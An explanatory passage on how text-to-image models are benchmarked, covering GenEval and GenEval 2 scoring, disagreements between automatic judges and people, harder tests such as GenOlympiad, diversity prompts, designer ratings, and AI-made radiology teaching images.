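The answers can be averaged over individual requirements or over whole pictures, with a picture counted as correct only if it meets every requirement. The two scores can differ widely. Suppose a model meets each of ten requirements 95 percent of the time. Its score per requirement is 95 percent, but if the failures are independent, only about 60 percent of its pictures (0.95 to the tenth power) meet all ten. Without that assumption, the share can range from 50 percent, if no picture has more than one fault, to 95 percent, if the faults always fall in the same pictures. With independent failures, the model would need to meet each requirement about 99 percent of the time to get all ten right in 90 percent of its pictures.

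*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often image models meet individual requirements and how often they meet every requirement in a prompt. It used 800 prompts, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", with three to ten requirements each, and people checked the pictures one requirement at a time. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, meeting 85.3 percent of the requirements but only 35.8 percent of the prompts in full. If failures were independent, the second figure would be about 38 percent, which is close, but this calculation overestimates success on the longest prompts. The four newest models in the study got almost none of those completely right, probably because long prompts contain more of the difficult kinds of requirement.

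### Where automatic judges disagree with people

GenEval's detector was trained on ordinary photographs, which usually show a dining table from above with chairs or people around it. When the 2025 model BAGEL generated a dining table that looked different, the detector reported a bench and no table. GenEval can also mark correct images of "a suitcase under a table" as wrong, because it compares the boxes around the two objects and rejects pairs that overlap too much.

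Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgments to see how much such errors matter. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, scored 44.8 percent on GenEval and 42.5 percent with human judges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, scored 75.4 percent on GenEval and 93.1 percent with human judges. GenEval scores tended to fall further below human scores for newer models. Gemini's 17.7-point gap is a serious problem because papers often report gains of two or three points on this test.

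Vision-language models make different mistakes when they judge images. Saxon (2024) reported in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* that the question-based judges of the time did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, a simple measure of similarity between a picture and its prompt, on a hard set of errors that image models had made on their own. Newer judges do better, but Kamath and colleagues found theirs stricter than people about actions such as chasing.

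Counting is also hard for an AI judge that has to answer in one step. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) compared an AI judge with people on 117 difficult questions. When asked directly, the judge agreed with people 68.4 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5 percent when the software gathered visible evidence first. For example, given a picture of 23 dice that should add up to 131, it draws a box around each die, checks the boxes, and uses a script to count and add.

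Hu and colleagues leave a picture out of the score if the software can't mark the evidence after several tries. Models with low scores lost more pictures this way, so if many of those pictures were bad, the published results make the weaker models look better than they are.

The score also depends on how the answers are combined. GenEval 2's automatic score takes the probability that the judge gives to each correct answer and computes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* probabilities. If nine requirements get 0.95 and one gets 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.86 and the geometric mean is 0.71. The failure lowers the geometric mean more, but a teacher who needed all ten requirements met would still reject the picture. People found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image fully met 31.0 percent of the GenEval 2 prompts, while its automatic score was 44.6. The GenEval 2 scores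 for 2026 models below are automatic, so they are probably also higher than the share of prompts each model fully meets.

### Which tests are saturated

The original GenEval is saturated, meaning the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. In published results that Chen and colleagues gathered, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew a single requested object 98 percent of the time but put two objects in the right positions only 7 percent of the time. Qwen-Image, with its official prompt rewriting, reached 87 percent on positions and 91 percent overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also with prompt rewriting, reached 96.7 percent in the human check by Kamath and colleagues.

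*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), a November report on an NVIDIA system, lists scores on both versions of the test. Here are the models with both:

| Model | GenEval | GenEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 89 | 81 |
| SenseNova-U1.5 | 92 | 55 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 91 | 43 |
| Qwen-Image | 87 | 34 |
| Z-Image | 84 | 31 |

GPT-Image-2 scores about the same as much smaller open-weight models on GenEval, but far higher than them on the newer GenEval 2. Four closed models have a GenEval 2 score but no GenEval score: Qwen-Image 3.0 with 76, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro with 68, Google's Nano Banana Pro with 59, and Qwen-Image 2.0 with 48. The report took the figures from other developers' papers and from leaderboards, so small differences may come from different test runs.

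Image models are also nearing the maximum scores on tests of lettering. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) describes two common measures. Word accuracy is the share of words that are correct, and normalized edit distance is based on how many characters would have to change to correct the text. If a poster should read "TREE FROG" but reads "TREE FORG", word accuracy is 50 percent, though only two of the nine characters are wrong. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* lists scores as high as 98.8 out of 100 on LongText-Bench, which tests long passages, and 94.8 on CVTG-2K, where each prompt asks for two to five separate pieces of text.

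### What image models of 2026 still get wrong

The technical report *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) breaks down the GenEval 2 result for Seedream 5.0 Pro:

| Type of requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Objects | 0.98 |
| Attributes, such as color and material | 0.95 |
| Positions | 0.88 |
| Counts, from two to seven | 0.81 |
| Actions, such as one animal chasing another | 0.55 |

Image models almost always get objects and attributes right when the prompt is short, though an attribute can still spread to the wrong place. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which Nano Banana Pro, asked for paisley-patterned pyramids, covered the whole picture in paisley.

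*GenOlympiad*, published by Hu and colleagues in October 2026, is a harder test meant to find the point where the best models fail. Each of its 801 prompts has at least one demanding requirement that someone can check by looking, such as a compass needle that points at the setting sun. The table gives the strict score, which is the share of pictures that pass every question, for six of the nine types of task. In the last column, the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote a web page that draws the picture, instead of sending a prompt to an image model.

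| Type of task | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-6 Astra writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 30.4 | 62.2 | 41.5 | 65.4 |
| Scenes that contradict common sense | 23.0 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 38.4 |
| Large numbers and exact measurements | 13.2 | 24.3 | 17.1 | 40.8 |
| Positions and perspective | 18.4 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 26.7 |
| Physical effects, such as gravity | 8.1 | 25.0 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
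| Answers the prompt leaves to work out | 6.5 | 55.8 | 38.1 | 58.4 |
| All nine types | 14.9 | 33.0 | 23.9 | 40.5 |

Nano Banana Pro was the best image model. OpenAI's models have improved steadily on the same prompts, from 5.2 for GPT-Image-1 to 6.0 for GPT-Image-1.5, 10.2 for GPT-Image-2 and 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5. GPT-Image-2.6 came out after the test. These scores are a poor guide to how well the models handle simple prompts, such as a leaf on a white background, because Hu and colleagues chose prompts that are difficult for the best models.

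Rewriting more than doubled the score of GPT-Image-2.5, whereas in the DALL-E 3 experiment it removed more than half the gain from a better model. GPT-4 had to guess at details in that experiment, while here the prompt already determines the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol can choose faces for 23 dice that add up to 131 and write them into the image prompt, so the image model only has to draw them. It could do much less about positions and perspective, where the strict score fell. Another rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1.

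The code-written pictures were more accurate but less attractive. An AI judge rated GPT-6 Astra's pictures 4.61 out of 10 for looks, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5's.

A benchmark score can reflect a whole system, not just the image model inside it. The NVIDIA image model in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* scored 31.7 on GenEval 2 by itself. The same image model scored 52.6 when NVIDIA's own language models planned, checked and selected pictures, and 65.4 when GPT-6 did so.

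### The same instruction in five models

Averages like these can also hide how differently models respond to the same words. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, asked five models for pictures of people in five occupations. One version of each prompt was neutral, such as "A CEO in an office", and the other added an instruction to show diversity. They made ten pictures with each version, and annotators recorded the gender and race they perceived. These are the results for software engineers:

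| Model | Asian / Black / White, neutral prompt (%) | Asian / Black / White, diversity prompt (%) | Women, neutral (%) | Women, diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 30 / 0 / 70 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0 | 43 |
| Imagen 4.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 70 / 20 / 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Grok-2 | 10 / 0 / 90 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 20 / 50 / 30 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 | 30 |
| DALL-E 3 | 90 / 10 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 | 100 |

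FLUX.1-dev moved close to an even mix. Grok-2 went from drawing only male engineers to only female ones, and it stopped drawing White engineers. DALL-E 3, whose engineers were already mostly Asian, became less varied. In other cases the instruction hardly changed the results. DALL-E 3's teachers were 90 percent Asian before the instruction and 89 percent after, and FLUX.1-dev's nurses stayed all female and mostly White.

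Part of the overcorrection may come from how people use the instruction. If a model makes each picture separately, it can't balance one against the other nine, so an instruction that makes a woman more likely in each picture can produce a set with only women. O'Malley and colleagues' custom GPT worked around this by drawing each skin tone at random from a table.

Ten pictures per prompt is a small sample, and Raza and colleagues ran no significance tests. A model with a 50 percent chance of drawing a woman in each picture would produce two or fewer women, or eight or more, in about 11 percent of sets of ten. Chance could easily explain a change from 70 to 60 percent at this sample size, but is unlikely to explain a change from 0 to 100 percent. Later models may also respond differently.

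### When professionals do the judging

A picture can follow its prompt and still be unusable for the job. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) asked working designers to rate AI output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt, its usability and its visual appeal. The prompts came from the designers' own kind of work and followed a project from first ideas to mockup to final refinement. The raters did not know which model had made each output. The table shows two of the ratings for advertising images.

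| Model | First ideas: follows prompt | First ideas: usable | Refinement: follows prompt | Refinement: usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 3.50 | 3.03 | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 3.13 | 2.93 | 4.03 | 3.53 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| FLUX.2 Pro | 3.27 | 3.03 | 3.63 | 3.67 |

At the refinement stage, three of the models followed the prompt about equally well, but Seedream 4.5 was half a point or more ahead in usability. Typography came up in about 34 percent of the designers' mentions at that stage, compared with 3 percent at the start. Across all the kinds of work in the study, refined outputs that scored 5 for usability finished in the top two of four 84 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for those that scored 1.

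The designers agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about how it looked. This supports measuring controllability with checkable questions, but it also means that a model with a perfect score could still disappoint half its users. With only 28 raters and one output per model for each prompt, small differences in the table could be due to chance.

Ren, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whole projects in *Design Anything, Design at Scale*. They wrote 228 client briefs in 19 fields, each asking for 6 to 24 files, such as renderings, posters and slide decks. A constraint counts as met only if it holds in every file it applies to, so if a name belongs on three posters and one misspells it, the constraint fails.

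All the systems in the comparison used GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst to make images, but the share of constraints they met ranged from 68.0 to 92.5 percent. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the language model, OpenAI's coding agent Codex met 78.1 percent and the researchers' system met 92.5 percent. Their system stores the constraints in a list outside the language model and can use a chosen design as a reference for later images. Its lead over Codex grew to 23 points on projects with 24 files, where there are more chances to lose track of a requirement. The researchers designed both their system and the test, but professional designers who didn't know which system had made which set also preferred their system's work.

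Designers did not always prefer the system that met more constraints. OpenDesign and JarvisHub met almost the same share of constraints (69.6 and 68.0 percent), and JarvisHub delivered fewer of the requested files, but designers clearly preferred its sets.

### Once or every time

An image model can be measured by how often at least one of several tries follows the prompt, or by how often all of them do. If each picture has an independent 80 percent chance of being right, at least one of five will be right 99.97 percent of the time, but all five will be right only 33 percent of the time. A designer who makes five pictures and keeps the best needs only one to be right. The teacher with forty worksheet leaves needs nearly all of them to be right, and even at 95 percent per leaf, the whole set would come out right only about 13 percent of the time.

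Most benchmark scores don't distinguish a model that always fails on certain prompts from one that sometimes fails on any prompt. GenEval's official procedure makes four pictures for each of its 553 prompts, according to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), and the score averages them all. A model could score 80 percent by always succeeding on 80 percent of the prompts and always failing on the rest, or by succeeding 80 percent of the time on every prompt. The second model would get all four pictures right for only about 41 percent of the prompts. The first is much easier to work with, because the user can learn which requests to avoid.

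In *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education*, Reith, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trainee doctor could use ordinary AI apps to make practice scans of children's heads, necks and spines. They wrote 22 scenarios, such as a particular kind of bleeding around the brain. For each scenario, they made five pictures with GPT-5, through Microsoft Copilot, and five with Gemini 3 Pro, which draws with Nano Banana Pro. They started a new chat for each picture and kept the wording the same. Eight pediatric radiologists, who didn't know which app had made each picture, marked the ones accurate enough for teaching.

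| GPT-5 result | Scenarios out of 22 |
|---|---|
| All five pictures had the right type of scan and the right plane | 20 |
| At least one picture was good enough to teach with, according to at least one radiologist | 19 |
| All five pictures were good enough, according to at least one radiologist | 2 |

GPT-5 followed the written instructions for the type of scan and the plane (the direction of the slice through the body) almost every time, but it drew the anatomy and the disease correctly far less often. Gemini got the type of scan right in all five pictures for only 2 scenarios, and some of its brain scans had what looked like ribs around the brain.

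The table's standard is lenient, since a picture needed acceptance from only one of the eight radiologists. Only 14 of GPT-5's 110 pictures and 5 of Gemini's were accepted by more than half of them. The abstract reports this difference as significant (p = .031), but the results section does not (p = .052). Fisher's exact test, which the researchers say they used, gives .052, so GPT-5's lead on this measure is borderline. The researchers advise against using either app to make teaching images.

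By the lenient standard, 59 of GPT-5's 110 pictures passed, or 54 percent. If every picture had the same 54 percent chance of passing, about 21 of the 22 scenarios would have had at least one acceptable picture, and about one would have had all five. In fact, 19 had at least one and 2 had all five, which suggests that some scenarios were easier than others, a difference the overall rate doesn't show. The radiologists agreed most about skull fractures, skull sutures and bleeding, while nobody accepted the GPT-5 coronal MRI of a failing shunt that the study reproduces.
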